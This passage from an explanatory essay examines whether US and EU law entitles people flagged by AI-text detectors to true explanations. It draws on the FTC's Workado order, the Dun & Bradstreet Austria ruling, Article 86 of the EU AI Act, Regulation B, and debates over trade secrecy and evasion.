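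The FTC described these explanations in its complaint but charged Workado only over the accuracy claim. It may have chosen the easier case, because the model's developers had already published figures that contradicted the 98%. The letter that the FTC required Workado to send its customers even expresses the hope that they will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing", which would mean relying on the colours.

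The same reasoning could also apply to a detector's claim to explain its verdicts. The law that the FTC enforced prohibits deceptive practices in general, and GPTZero's claim to explain "exactly why text is AI" is a factual claim that an experiment could support or refute. Competent evidence would presumably include deletion tests with random controls, on the kinds of documents that customers submit. GPTZero's test of Deep Scan lacked those controls, so it would be only partial evidence.

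The order itself would be harder to apply to explanations. It applies only to Workado, and it covers claims about detecting AI content, which arguably don't include claims about the reasons for a verdict. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note from the law firm Crowell, adds that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing. A cautious vendor could also avoid the problem by claiming less. For example, it would need only accurate counts to support the statement "AI uses this phrase twenty times as often as people do."

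### The right to know the logic actually applied

EU data protection law goes further than the FTC did, because it gives individuals a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In the leading case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

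In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person in her position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. The company therefore had to explain how it reached the real result and why that result differed from the one it had given her.

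The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough. The Court suggested that a company might only need to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the student, that would be something like "without these four sentences, your essay would have scored 0.62". A list of phrases that the network never received would not meet the requirement, even if those phrases are common in AI text.

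The Viennese court that referred the case had also asked whether the woman must be able to check the explanation. Its expert thought Dun & Bradstreet should give her the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. She could have searched that list for people with data similar to hers but very different scores, which would have given her something much like Le Merrer and Trédan's incoherent pairs. The Court of Justice didn't adopt the expert's recommendations. She has a right to a true explanation, but not necessarily to everything she would need to verify it herself.

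A student would also have to show that the decision was based solely on automated processing and significantly affected them, because the right covers only such decisions. If a panel reads the essay and questions the student, the university will say that people made the decision. That defence would be much weaker if the university failed every essay above a certain score. In a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A student could argue that the same applies to a detector's score when a panel merely endorses it, but an essay's AI score differs from a credit score in many ways and a court might reject the comparison.

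### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

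Whether a detector counts as high-risk is less certain. The high-risk uses in education listed in Annex III of the Act include evaluating learning outcomes and detecting prohibited behaviour by students "during tests". Software that monitors students in an exam clearly falls under the second. A detector that scans an essay written at home may not, unless the essay counts as a test. A university could argue that the detector doesn't evaluate learning outcomes either, but a student whose essay got a zero because of an "AI" verdict could argue that it does.

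The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, and vendors often describe detectors this way. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. GPTZero predicts whether a text comes from a second-language writer before judging it, which might count as profiling. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The final version could narrow the dispute.

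It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it may already apply. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in Chapter III, section 1, so until December 2027 a university can argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

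Even then, the student might learn little about the detector. The explanation comes from the university and concerns the detector's role in the decision. "The detector's score led us to investigate, and we then relied on your lack of drafts" might be a complete answer, although it doesn't explain the score.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have entitled people refused credit by US lenders to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach the passing score. By that standard, telling someone only that their essay scored 87% on an AI detector wouldn't count as giving a reason.

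The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to be factors it actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to her creditworthiness. A lender would break this rule if it showed her a list of habits common among people who default but hadn't scored those habits. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

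The rule leaves some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. The commentary accepts at least two methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants at or just above the passing score, or with the average among all applicants. Take an applicant with 20 points for income and 10 for card balances (all the numbers here are invented):

| | Income | Card balances |
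|---|---|---|
| Her points | 20 | 10 |
| Average at or just above the passing score | 30 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 24 | 22 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income by the first method (10 points) and on card balances by the second (12 points). Both reasons are legally acceptable, and both describe factors that the lender scored. The difference comes from the baseline, as it can with a detector's attributions. So two lenders with identical models could give different reasons and still meet a duty to give true ones.

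These rules cover lenders, not schools, but they show that a legal system can require companies to give reasons tied to the actual calculation without making them publish their models. Giving such reasons is easier for a lender with a points table than for the vendor of a neural detector.

### Secrecy and the alternatives to publication

Vendors' two arguments for secrecy are that disclosure would help competitors and that it would help people evade detection.

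Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy, and the Court of Justice accepted that a trade secret can limit what an individual sees. But the company can't decide that for itself. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much to pass on. The Court also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. Antunes, an intellectual property specialist, concludes in the commentary *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (2025) that laws and practices that treat trade secrecy as an automatic reason to refuse access need revision.

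The argument that explanations help people evade detection is harder to dismiss, because it becomes stronger as explanations improve. If a report correctly identifies the four sentences that produced a verdict, a student who did use ChatGPT knows which four to rewrite, whereas an unfaithful list would lead her to rewrite the wrong ones. A vendor could therefore reasonably hesitate to give every user its most faithful explanation.

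But anyone with an account can edit a text and resubmit it until the score falls, so withholding reasons only slows evasion. Vendors also publish lists of phrases to avoid. Workado even advertised that its tool could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content", so it could hardly have defended secrecy as a way to prevent evasion.

Disclosure only to a court or an auditor largely answers both objections, since neither has an essay to disguise or a rival product to sell. An expert working for either could limit the report to what changed the verdict. The student would have to trust the expert, as she already has to trust the vendor.

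Under the Workado order, the FTC can demand the company's test records within ten days, but the public can't. The FTC's analysis of the draft order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online beside each claim, but the final order dropped it. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already offered enough protection.

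Confidential review also takes time and money, and a misconduct panel can't order a vendor to take part. A university's contract could require the vendor to keep old versions of the detector and rerun disputed essays. Otherwise, the student may have to go to court over a workshop or a single grade. Newby waited 14 months for a judgment that didn't explain his score. The woman in Austria won a final ruling in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain her assessment, and more than five years later she was still in court trying to enforce it.
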